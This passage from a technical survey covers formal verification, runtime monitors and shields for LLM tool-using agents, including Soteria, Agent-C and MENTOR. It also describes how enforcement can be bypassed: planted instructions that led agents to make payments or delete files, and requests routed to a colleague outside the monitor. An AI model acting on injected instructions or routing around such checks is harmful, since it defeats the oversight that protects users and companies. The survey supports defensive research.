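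CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so its rules can't refer to what a tool returns. It also drops the conditions on branches, which can cause false alarms. Suppose a plan asks for approval if the address is external, then uses one tool to email external addresses and another to email internal ones. The checker considers a path that skips approval, as if the address were internal, and then uses the tool for external addresses. No real run can follow this path, but the checker rejects the plan because of it.

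### Soteria

Soteria keeps the conditions on branches. He and colleagues have a language model write each plan as a set of states connected by tool calls, with a condition on each branch. A program translates the plan for Dafny, a verifier that proves claims about programs with the help of an SMT solver. The verifier checks three properties:

- **Tool contracts.** Each tool has a *precondition*, which must hold before the call, and a *postcondition*, which the proof may assume afterwards. Every call in the plan must satisfy the tool's precondition.
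- **Progress.** The plan must never reach a state where no branch applies. If one branch covers bookings up to 24 hours old, another has to cover older ones.
- **Policy compliance.** The proof uses an imaginary log that records the order, arguments and result of every relevant call. At the end of every path, the log must satisfy all the rules.

Under one airline rule, before the agent cancels a reservation, it must check that none of the flights in it has been flown. In the paper's example, the first plan is to look up the reservation, work out its age and cancel it. The log for that path contains a cancellation but no earlier check, so the proof fails. Soteria sends the failed rule back to the planner, which can try up to eight times.

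The planner can also use *sub-plans*, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as cancelling or refunding. The verifier treats each one as a single tool with a contract. In one test, sub-plans raised the share of plans that passed from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

The log records which tool produced a value but not which call. If a plan looks up two reservations and then refunds the first customer the price of the second reservation, it would still pass a rule that the refund amount must come from a lookup of the same reservation. This is because the plan has looked up the first reservation and the amount did come from a lookup.

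He et al. tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 involving files and other office tools. Soteria broke no rules, while existing systems avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative.

The perfect record comes from Soteria's runtime monitor, which checks every call against the rules and blocks violations, even if the plan was never fully verified. Without the monitor, agents using verified plans with sub-plans followed the rules in only 80% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 74% and 54% for unverified plans in the same setting. Most plans passed verification in the GPT-5.4-mini test, so many of the remaining violations probably happened because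 the agent departed from its plan, which Soteria normally treats as guidance.

The 100% score is also not fully independent, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. While auditing the results, the researchers corrected wrong rules and added missing ones. This improved the rules, but the score doesn't show how often the first version would have let a real policy violation through.

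Soteria's gain in completed tasks is less certain. In five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor, 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the main airline test with the same model, Soteria cost more than AgentSpec (about 12.5 cents per task versus 3.2), mainly because it makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. Its proofs also assume that the tools' contracts are accurate, and its plans can't contain cycles.

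### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call as the model generates it and needs no plan. Rules use predicates such as `Before` and `After`. For example, a rule can require the agent to find the user's ID before it reads an order, and require that this ID match the order's owner. Rules can also query the current data through functions that the tools' developers provide.

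Agent-C translates the rules and the calls so far into first-order logic, adds the proposed call, and uses Z3 to check whether at least one continuation of the session would satisfy all the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, or if the solver gives no answer, Agent-C rejects the call and the model tries again. With open models, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the output, but with models behind a commercial interface it has to prompt again from the start.

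This approach handles some liveness rules. If a rule requires every opened ticket to be closed, the agent may open one, because a later call could close it. If the agent then tries to finish with the ticket still open, no later call can close it, so Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error. Agent-C can detect the missing call but can't ensure that the agent makes it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 34 adversarial tasks, in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Agent-C reached 100% conformance with all five models and prevented all the harmful outcomes they had defined. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29.4% of the adversarial retail tasks. On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share that this model completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5%. With the open model Qwen3-32B, it increased the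 average time for ordinary tasks by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. As with Soteria, the researchers measured conformance against the same policy that the system enforces.

Agent-C's language has no `next`, and its ordering predicates can't express R4 either. Compare these two sessions:

```
read, approve, read, approve, email, approve
read, approve, read, email, approve
```

The first session obeys R4, but the second breaks it because the email follows a read that nobody has approved yet. Each predicate only tests whether one kind of call comes somewhere before or after another. In both sessions, every email has an earlier approval, every read has a later approval, and all the other comparisons also give the same results. No combination of these predicates can therefore accept the first session and reject the second. The developer can fix this by storing the monitor's bit as tool data and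 writing a rule that checks it.

According to He and colleagues, VeriPlan checks a model's schedules against LTL formulas before execution, but its plans have no branches and it has no runtime monitor. Nikolaou and colleagues describe TraceFix, which model-checks a protocol for agents and repairs it using counterexamples. It then gives the agents the verified protocol as prompts and uses a separate monitor during the run.

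### Checking the plan or watching the run

A plan checker needs the whole plan and a description of what each tool does. It can reject a bad plan before the agent changes anything, and it covers branches that a particular run may never take. But it has to guess or ignore facts that only become known later, such as whether a record is confidential. Its result also applies only if the agent follows the plan. CaMeL's interpreter ensures this by running the program that CaMeLoT checked. Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the steps in the plan, but its default mode lets the agent make other calls and relies on the monitor to block violations.

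A monitor needs only the events so far and the current facts. It suits conversations, where the agent can't plan far ahead because it doesn't know what the customer will say. But it must observe every relevant call, and it may block a call after the agent has already done part of the task.

Suppose the company adds a rule that every cancelled order must eventually be refunded. The agent cancels an order at a customer's request, then looks up the account and finds that it is frozen. R3 blocks the refund, so the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A monitor that checks only past calls allows the cancellation because it breaks no rule at that point. Agent-C's method would allow it too, since a refund is still possible. A shield would also have to check whether the agent can guarantee the refund whatever its environment does.

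A plan checker that keeps branch conditions can find the problem before the plan runs. One path ends with a cancelled order and no refund, so the plan fails the check. The planner can repair it by looking up the account first and cancelling the order only if the account is active. If someone freezes the account between the lookup and the refund, the monitor still has to block the refund, and the company is left with a cancelled order that it can't yet refund.

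The published experiments don't show how much each kind of check contributes. Soteria's tests add the components one at a time, with the monitor last, so they never combine the monitor with unverified plans. They show that verified plans need a monitor, but not how many more tasks an agent with a monitor completes when a verifier also checks its plans.

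## Computing, checking and storing shields

Before a shield can block an action, a program has to compute the states from which the agent can avoid every violation, whatever its environment does.

### A budget of five calls

Suppose an agent may use at most five calls in a session. To change an order, it opens a transaction, which uses one call, and later closes it, which uses two. Every other step, including waiting, uses one. The agent must never run out of calls while a transaction is open, because the order would then stay locked.

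A step-by-step filter checks only whether the next state breaks the rule. With two calls left, it lets the agent open a transaction because one call will remain. But closing the transaction takes two calls, so any further step would use up the last call and break the rule. The filter can then only block every step, which still leaves the order locked.

A state consists of the number of calls left, from 0 to 5, and whether a transaction is open, so there are 12 states. To compute the shield, a program removes bad states until nothing changes:

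1. It removes "0 left, open", which is the violation itself.
2. It removes "1 left, open", because every step from there leads to the state it has just removed.
3. It finds nothing else to remove. From "2 left, open", the agent can close the transaction and end the session at "0 left, closed".

The ten remaining states are the *winning region*. The shield allows a step only if it leads to one of them:

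| Step | Filter requires | Shield requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open a transaction | at least 2 calls left | at least 3 calls left |
| Close it | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| Other step with a transaction open | at least 2 | at least 3 |
| Other step with none open | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The thresholds don't depend on the size of the budget. With 1,000 calls, the winning region has 2,000 of 2,002 states, and the agent still needs at least three calls left to open a transaction. The company could enforce this shield with two deny rules in a language like Cedar, if the application supplies the number of calls left and the state of the transaction.

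### The safety game

In this example, the agent's choices alone determine the next state. Usually the next state also depends on a tool's result, a customer or another agent. A *safety game* treats all of these as one opponent, the environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses one of that action's possible results, and the agent wins if the game never reaches a bad state.

Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, describe the standard solution, which works backwards from the bad states. At the agent's turn, a state is lost if *every* move leads to a lost state. At the environment's turn, it is lost if *any* move does. The winning region `W` is what remains, and it is the largest set that satisfies

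`W = {s : s is safe, and some action in s has all its possible results in W}`

Suppose that closing a transaction can fail, and that a failed attempt uses both calls and leaves the transaction open. If it can fail any number of times, the environment can exhaust any budget, so the shield never lets the agent open a transaction. If it can fail only once per session, the state needs another bit to record whether the failure has happened. Until it has, an open transaction needs four remaining calls, enough for two attempts to close it. With a budget of five, the agent can therefore open a transaction only as its first step.

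Solving a game takes time polynomial in the number of states. When there are very many states, binary decision diagrams can help, as they do in model checking.

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) defines a shield as a strategy that gives each state a set of allowed actions, so that every run following it is safe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) also requires a shield to be *nonblocking*, meaning that the agent never runs out of allowed actions. Without this condition, a strategy that blocked every action would count as a shield.

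The *most permissive* strategy allows an action exactly when all its possible results lie in `W`. Every other nonblocking safe strategy allows a subset of these actions, so the shield blocks no action unnecessarily, given its model of the environment. Liveness properties have no most permissive strategy in general. If the agent must eventually close a ticket, it can wait any finite number of steps first, but a strategy that always allows another wait also allows waiting forever.

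Bloem and co-authors introduced shields for reactive systems in 2015. In 2018, Alshiekh and co-authors applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) credits this line of work with popularising the idea.

### Offering actions or correcting them

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that can deliver a shield in two ways. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. With two calls left and a transaction open, a pre-shield offers only "close", while a post-shield lets the agent pick "wait" and closes the transaction instead. (Corsi and colleagues use the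 same names for another distinction. To them, pre-shielding means using a shield during training, and post-shielding means using it in deployment.)

A post-shield is *minimally intervening* if it changes an action only when that action could lead out of the winning region. Corsi and colleagues prove that such a shield must let through every action that the most permissive strategy allows and replace any other action with an allowed one. There may be several safe replacements, and choosing the best one is an open problem. For robots, Corsi and colleagues pick the control input closest to the original.

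A shield should usually block a forbidden tool call and show the agent which calls are allowed, rather than substitute the closest allowed call. If a shield changed a forbidden refund of 600 to one of 500, for example, the company would pay an amount that neither the customer nor the agent had proposed.

### Shields that accept some risk

The worst-case shield forbids every transaction if closing can fail repeatedly, however rarely it does. A *probabilistic shield* uses the likelihood of each result instead. TempestPy computes the risk of an action `a` in state `s` as

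`risk(s, a) = sum over s' of P(s' given s, a) × lowest achievable chance of a violation from s'`

The risk of an action `a` is the chance of a violation if the agent takes `a` now and acts as safely as possible from then on. The user sets a threshold, and the shield allows every action whose risk does not exceed it.

Suppose each attempt to close a transaction fails with probability 10%, independently of the others. The agent's safest course after opening one is to try to close it at once:

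| Calls left before opening | Attempts it can afford | Risk of opening |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |

The agent may open a transaction only with all five calls left if the threshold is 5%, but with three or more left if it is 10%.

Bad luck can lead to a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. With a 5% threshold, this happens if the agent opens a transaction at the start and the first attempt to close it fails. The agent then has two calls left, so another attempt has a risk of 10%, and waiting makes the violation certain. In such states, TempestPy's pre-shield allows the actions with the lowest risk, which here means another attempt.

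The threshold applies to each action separately and does not limit the risk of a whole session. Suppose a file converter leaks a confidential record in 5% of uses, and the agent could avoid all further risk by not using it again. Each use then has a risk of 5%, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows it every time. After 20 uses, the chance of at least one leak is 64%. A time limit can also leave out later risks. In the code example in Pranger and Könighofer's paper, the property covers only the next 15 steps, so a violation at step 16 does not count.

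If other parties may act against the agent, TempestPy can treat them as opponents and reserve probabilities for random events. The user must always provide a model of the environment and a function that maps each observation to a state of that model. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically only for their own collection of small grid worlds, so a company would have to write its own model for its refund agent.

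### Storing a shield

The simplest way to store a shield is a table that lists the allowed actions for each state. The tool Uppaal Coshy computes shields for systems with continuous quantities such as speed and height. It divides the range of each quantity into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and stores the allowed actions for each cell. In its main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing and decides every tenth of a second whether to hit it. With 1,300 intervals for speed, 550 for height and two modes, the table has 1,430,000 cells.

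Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so an algorithm called CAAP merges them into larger rectangular regions. It starts with one cell and expands it in one direction at a time. An expansion must satisfy three conditions: all cells in the new region allow the same actions; it doesn't overlap a finished region; and it doesn't cut another region so that the rest is no longer a rectangle. The result can be stored as a *decision tree*, which compares one quantity with a threshold at each branch and has a set of allowed actions at each leaf. For the budget example, the tree has six leaves instead of 12 table entries:

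```
transaction open:
    fewer than 2 left  -> nothing
    exactly 2 left     -> close
    3 or more left     -> close, other step
no transaction open:
    0 left             -> nothing (the session is over)
    1 or 2 left        -> other step
    3 or more left     -> open, other step
```

Brorholt and colleagues report these savings for Uppaal Coshy, where the number of regions is the size after merging:

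| Model | Cells | Regions | Cells per region | Time to compute | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the table. Part of the reduction for the bouncing ball was easy, because half of its cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and all of those cells are unsafe. Small size matters most for devices with little memory. An enforcement point on a server could hold the full table. 2,972 regions are still too many for a person to review.

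These shields also have weaker guarantees than safety games provide in theory. Uppaal Coshy can't compute every possible result for every point in a cell, so it simulates a few starting points per cell and can miss rare outcomes. The researchers therefore tested the finished shields on 10,000 simulated runs per model and found no violations. At 99% confidence, the chance of a violation is below about 0.053% per run, which could still mean up to 530 violations in a million runs. A model with a moderate number of discrete states, like the budget, doesn't need this approximation, because a program can examine every state and result.

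The choice of variables affects the size of a shield even before any merging. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) give the example of an object circling an obstacle. With a coarse grid of square cells, some point in each cell appears to lead towards the obstacle, so the algorithm removes every cell. If the grid uses angle and distance from the centre instead, the distance never changes, and the algorithm removes only the cells that touch the obstacle. Uppaal Coshy applies the same idea to the bouncing ball by replacing height with mechanical energy. The grid then has 1,300 cells instead of 1,430,000, takes 5 seconds to solve and merges into 79 regions.

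A similar change helps with tool calls. Suppose the agent has 100 calls and can have several transactions open at once. In a tree that tests calls and transactions separately, the agent needs at least three calls left to open the first transaction, five to open a second while the first is open, and seven to open a third while both are open. Instead, define *slack* as the number of calls left minus two for each open transaction. Opening a transaction reduces the slack by three, closing one takes two calls and leaves the slack unchanged, and any other step reduces it by one. The agent can then open a transaction whenever the slack is at least three, however many are already open.

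Someone has to find such a variable, and finding the smallest strategy is hard in general. Geeraerts and colleagues study strategies that specify one safe move in some states and leave the agent free in the others. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a winning strategy that specifies moves in at most k states, even if the input lists every state. A shield lists all safe moves, so this result doesn't directly apply to CAAP. But CAAP is a heuristic too, and it may miss even simple improvements.

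Their own method uses an ordering among states. In one example, two players take turns putting one or two of eight balls into an urn, and whoever plays last loses. The smallest winning strategy specifies moves in five states. With an ordering that shows which states are at least as difficult as others for the same player, the program needs to store only two moves and can compute the rest. The thresholds in the budget example rely on a similar ordering, since having more calls left never makes a safe step unsafe.

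### When the rules change

A company that adds a rule may need a new shield. Preparing a shield for every combination of 20 optional rules would mean computing 1,048,576 shields, and computing one from scratch after each change could cause delays. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per rule in advance. When several rules are in force, the *dynamic shield* allows only the actions that all their shields allow, then removes any states in which no action is left.

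The second step is necessary because two shields can each allow an action that leads to a dead end when both rules apply. Suppose the company adds the rule "never close a transaction on a frozen account", and frozen accounts stay frozen for the whole session. With five calls left, the budget shield lets the agent open a transaction on a frozen account, because there are enough calls to close it. The new rule's shield also allows this, because it forbids only closing. But the agent can never close the transaction, and once it has two calls left, the budget shield allows only "close" while the other shield forbids it. The algorithm removes this state and works backwards until the combined shield no longer lets the agent open a transaction on a frozen account at all.

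Corsi and colleagues tested this on a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, and the robot never hit one. Preparing the shields took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Updating was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. A few seconds per update may be too slow for a moving robot, but a company's rules change much less often.

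A new shield can't help if the agent is already outside the new winning region. For example, if the rule about frozen accounts takes effect while the agent has a transaction open on a frozen account, a violation is already unavoidable. The researchers solve this by treating everything their robot can't yet see as unsafe and keeping the old shield until a new one covers the robot's current position. A company could similarly apply new rules only to sessions with no open transactions.

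### When no shield exists

If the initial state is outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee that the agent follows the rules, and the specification is *unrealizable*. Suppose an agent with five calls left takes over an open transaction, and closing it can fail up to twice. Two failed attempts use four calls, and the one that remains is not enough for a third attempt.

An engineer who knows only that no shield exists has little idea what to change. If she also knows the reason is that closing can fail twice, she could raise the budget to six calls or make the closing tool reliable enough to fail at most once. In 2025, Andoni Rodríguez and co-authors presented a method that finds such explanations by *unrolling* the specification, which means writing out what it requires over a limited number of steps. The method produces two kinds of explanation. An unconditional explanation is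 a fixed series of events, such as the two failures, that defeats the agent whatever it does.

In a conditional explanation, the events depend on the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must promise a customer either a refund or a replacement before it knows which is possible, and at most one of them can turn out to be unavailable. No single event defeats both choices, but the environment can freeze the account if the agent promises a refund, or sell the last item if the agent promises a replacement.

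Games with a finite number of states can't directly represent amounts of money with no upper limit. Pranger and Könighofer point to work that extends shields to *LTL modulo theories*, which is linear temporal logic whose conditions can compare numbers or other values. One way to solve such a game is to group the values by which comparisons the agent can make true. Suppose the agent must always pay at least half of a customer's claim but never more than 500. The infinitely many possible claims then fall into two groups, those up to 1,000, where the agent can satisfy both rules, and those above 1,000, where it can't. A program solves the game using these two groups, and an SMT solver picks an actual amount when the agent has to pay.

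Here, no shield exists unless something limits claims to 1,000, as a claim of 1,200 shows. This grouping works directly when each comparison uses values from a single step. A rule with a running total carries a number from one step to the next, which can create infinitely many situations, so a method for such rules may never finish.

### MENTOR, a shield for tool-using agents

Most shield research deals with robots, games and physical controllers. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies shields to language-model agents that follow a written company manual. In its main example, an agent books business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for trips under 500 km, and may choose business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full.

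Before deployment, a group of language models translates the manual into two kinds of rules. The rules about order are in temporal logic. In the notation used earlier for R4, with `x` and `y` as the origin and destination, they look like this:

```
(NOT book(x, y)) weak_until check_distance(x, y)
always (short(x, y) -> always NOT book_flight(x, y))
eventually booked(x, y)
```

MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The rules about arguments, such as the one on business class, are SMT constraints.

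A program turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its tools. In each state, it marks calls as unsafe if they break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if they help complete an outstanding duty. When the agent proposes an unsafe call, MENTOR blocks it, quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests a call to make first. If only an argument is wrong, the SMT solver looks for a permitted value. For example, if the agent tries to make a forbidden business-class booking, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding.

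These suggestions matter because an agent that only receives refusals often gets stuck. On one booking task, AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor also used in Soteria's tests, blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. In another test, a guard that uses a language model to judge calls blocked 50 in a row, including harmless lookups.

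MENTOR can deliver its decisions as text. If it has access to the model's next-token probabilities, it can instead apply them while the model is writing a call. It then sets the probability of a token to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progressing ones. For example, if `book_train` is safe and `book_flight` is not, the shared beginning `book_` stays available. MENTOR checks the complete call again before it runs, because the call can still combine arguments that are not allowed together.

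The main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all five of five runs. These are the results for two commercial models on MANTRA, a benchmark by the same team, using text feedback:

| Task area | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
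| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each area has only 43 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The shield may also make an agent more consistent without raising its average. Haiku completed 67% of single airline runs both with and without it. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from another team, text feedback raised the score of Llama 3.1, a small open model, from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks.

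MENTOR did better than the other guards in most comparisons. With the open model Qwen3.6, however, AgentSpec had a slightly higher average than MENTOR over single runs in two of the four MANTRA areas. AgentSpec's rules for these tests came from MENTOR's translation process, so the comparison mainly measures how well the systems enforce rules.

The shield has gaps that safety-game theory rules out. MENTOR computes the game from the temporal rules alone and checks arguments separately, which is like intersecting two shields without removing the dead ends. For example, the game can mark booking a flight as the way to make progress even if only business-class seats are left and the trip isn't urgent. In the MANTRA tests, the shield also stopped enforcing outstanding duties after 25 calls, so an agent could finish without completing them. Because MENTOR controls only tool calls, its designers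 say it is unsuitable for tasks that involve conversations with people, which excludes much of a refund agent's work.

While the agent is running, MENTOR also relies on a language model, the *labeler*, to turn the user's request and any plain-language tool results into facts that the rules can test, such as whether a distance is under 500 km. The decision to allow or block a call is then deterministic. Using GPT-4.1 as the labeler cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task.

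A poor labeler can make the shield worse than having none. In one area, the open model Qwen3 completed 33% of tasks in all five runs without a shield. With MENTOR and GPT-4.1 as the labeler, it completed 80% in all three runs. When Anand and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with any of five open models, without training them for the job, the share fell to between 2% and 7%. With a small open model they had trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%. But in the retail area, the choice of labeler made little difference.

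## Whether the checked rules are the intended rules

Suppose a solver reports that `refund_ok AND frozen` is unsatisfiable, and an engineer tells her manager that the agent can't refund a frozen account. The proof is about a formula, while her claim is about an agent with access to money. To get from one to the other, she needs five premises:

1. The formal rules match what the company meant by its policy.
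2. The property she checked describes the harm the company fears.
3. The query represents the rules and the requests faithfully.
4. Every action that could cause the harm passes through the enforcement point.
5. The facts that reach the rules are true.

Any of these can be false while the proof remains valid. If the last four hold, the agent can't refund a frozen account even if the rules differ from what the company meant, because the enforcement point applies the rules as written. To claim more broadly that the agent follows the policy, she also needs the rules to match the policy. That broader claim includes harms nobody has written a property for, and requests that should succeed.

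### How each premise can fail

Under R4, a human approval ends the block on external email. Suppose the agent reads a customer's medical note, and a supervisor approves one email to the customer's insurer. The agent can now send the same note to any other address. The company meant to approve one message, but R4 lifts the block until the next confidential read. The engineer can fix this by recording the recipient and the message with each approval, but someone has to notice the mismatch first. One way to find such mismatches is to generate short sessions in which the rules barely allow or barely block an email, and have the policy's owner judge each one.

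**Property and harm.** The company fears large payouts that nobody has approved, so the engineer proves that every refund above 500 has a supervisor's approval. The agent still pays the owner of a 1,200 order three refunds of 400, each of which R1 permits. Yu and colleagues saw a similar failure in a banking test, where the rules allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. The user had only asked a question, but a planted instruction led the agent to send four payments of 10,000 dollars to a known payee. For refunds, the engineer can state the property in terms of the total refunded per order, but the application must then supply that total.

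A hand-written SMT query can differ from the live code. The engineer's query declares `amount` as a whole number, but the live code receives a refund of 500.40, rounds it to 500 for the comparison in R1, and passes the original amount to the payment tool. Her proof doesn't cover this case. Cedar reduces this risk by generating queries with a compiler that has been proved correct. For a hand-written query, she can run random requests through both the formula and the live code and compare the decisions. Some of the requests must include amounts with cents to test this case.

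**Actions outside the enforcement point.** The agent can't refund a frozen account, but it can email a colleague in accounts and ask him to do it, since R4 restricts only external email. The company can close this gap by putting the same rules in front of the payment system, where they also apply to the colleague. Palumbo and colleagues list technical gaps in FORGE. It doesn't cover code that opens raw network connections, can miss events if a single operation starts several tasks at once, and doesn't check the agent's final answer. In their AgentDojo tests, when the software also repeated the user's request to the agent as an extra defence, the few attacks that still succeeded all made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer. A refund agent could similarly promise a customer money without calling any tool.

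**Facts.** R2 depends on `approved`. Suppose the enforcement point sets it to true whenever a supervisor's note on the account contains the word "approved". A note about order 17 would then also permit a refund on order 71, and so would a note that reads "not approved". Yu and colleagues found similar faults in their own system. One condition is meant to test whether the user requested a given action, but it can be true if the user requested any change at all. In one run, the user had asked for an email, which allowed a planted instruction to create a calendar event. In another, the enforcement point treated a number in the user's list as a file ID, and the agent deleted a file nobody had asked it to delete. Facts supplied by a language model carry a similar risk, as MENTOR's results with weaker labelers showed.

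The company can store each approval as a record with an order number and an amount, and have R2 compare both with the call. It can also make missing facts lead to refusals under R3, as they already do under R2.

### One clause, three formal rules

The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations and gives the agent a written company policy. Its airline policy requires the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Yu and colleagues formalise this so that each change needs its own "yes". Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules accept a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about another reservation. Yu's team also used a language model as a judge, and it counted one "yes" as covering all the changes the agent had just announced.

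All three readings are consistent, so no solver can choose between them. The choice greatly affects the results. Without enforcement, Yu's team measured an airline violation rate of 66.3% on the reading that each change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover a group of changes, the rate is 36.8%.

A translation can also omit a clause. Both τ²-bench policies that Palumbo's team formalised require the agent to make only one tool call at a time. Neither the team's rules nor the benchmark's scoring covers this clause, and the airline agent broke it in about a third of its tool-calling turns, with or without FORGE.

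### Faults that a program can find

Yu's team had an open model with 26 billion parameters translate the airline and retail policies. The model could choose conditions only from a list that people had prepared, and every rule had to have the form "block this tool when this condition holds". In an earlier version without these limits, some rules had blocked exactly the cases that the policy permits. The model translated each policy five times, and a program then checked every candidate rule against the tool descriptions. It repaired or rejected these:

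| Fault | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool that the agent needs to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Requires a fact that no available tool can establish | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

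A single misreading can appear in this table up to five times, once per translation. The program merged duplicates and dropped rules that most of the translations lacked, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

To measure what the checks contribute, the team generated new candidates and compiled them with and without the checks. With all checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work. With all checks on, every remaining rule could work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator doesn't remove the need for checks.

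These checks need no solver, but they examine only one rule at a time, and some faults involve several. Suppose one rule requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before looking up an order, and another requires the lookup to come first. Each rule is fine alone, but together they permanently block both tools. Yu and colleagues confirm that their checks accept such a pair. If the rules only require facts and never forbid them, a program can find the deadlock by starting with no facts and repeatedly adding whatever the allowed tools can establish, until nothing new appears. Any tool still blocked at that point can never run.

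In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to write Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, schema mismatches, conflicts and rules that have no effect. The model can try again up to three times, using the error messages. Other language models assess whether the rules match the prose. Cedar's tools give the same result every time, but a model that assesses meaning can misread the policy, just like the model that wrote the rules.

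Mondl and colleagues tested this on an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of the policy's 88 rules. The team replayed recorded runs through their generated rules and some extra rules that a language model had transcribed from the earlier researchers' software. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

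Mondl and colleagues attribute their high block rates to covering more of the policy than the hand-coded rules did, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the blocks were right. A rule set that denied every change would have blocked all 259 runs. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Because the agents in the recordings never received these refusals, we can't tell from the replay how many would have asked for confirmation and then finished the task.

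### Consistent rules with the wrong meaning

A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler that Yu's team built turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule had no type errors, could fire, and contradicted no other rule. A solver could have caught the error only if someone had written a property that the rule violated, such as "the agent can request payment of an overdue bill".

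Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying old conversations in which an agent had completed its task without enforcement. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. Their method flags a rule for a particular tool if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to that tool in successful runs. The method needs no language model, but it needs recordings of the agent making calls that the policy allows.

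A milder fault stayed below that threshold. The airline policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic-economy booking but allows the customer to change cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. The team's hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so they agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made when the team replayed the airline conversations. The team found the mistake by having a language model judge refusals against the full policy and then examining the cases where it disagreed. Comparing the compiled rules with the hand-written airline rules of Palumbo and colleagues, which allow the cabin change, could also have revealed it.

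Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automate such a comparison. Their aim is to create test tasks for agents rather than rules to enforce. From the same part of a manual, a language model separately generates two descriptions of correct behaviour. One is a list of checks on the sequence of tool calls, and the other is a model of which calls are allowed in each state and how they change it. An SMT solver then searches, up to a fixed length, for two kinds of sequence:

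- one that passes all the checks but breaks the model
- one that the model allows but that fails exactly one check

Suppose the checks for the refund agent require only that it read the order before paying, while the model also requires an active account. The solver would return a sequence in which the agent reads the order and then refunds a frozen account. Like any counterexample, this sequence doesn't show whether the error is in the checks or the model. The system tries to repair the descriptions and asks a person only if that fails. Anand and colleagues used the system to produce 285 tasks in six domains, some with manuals of more than 50 pages.

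Agreement between the two descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model produces both from the same text. If it misinterprets a sentence the same way both times, the solver finds no difference. The cabin rule shows that both versions can share an error even when people write one of them by hand.

Palumbo's team tested translations into Datalog more directly. Their pipeline splits the policy into numbered requirements and applies three tests:

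- **Coverage.** Every requirement must have at least one rule, and every rule must cite a requirement.
- **Faithfulness.** A language model that sees only the rule describes it in English, and the pipeline compares this description with the original requirement.
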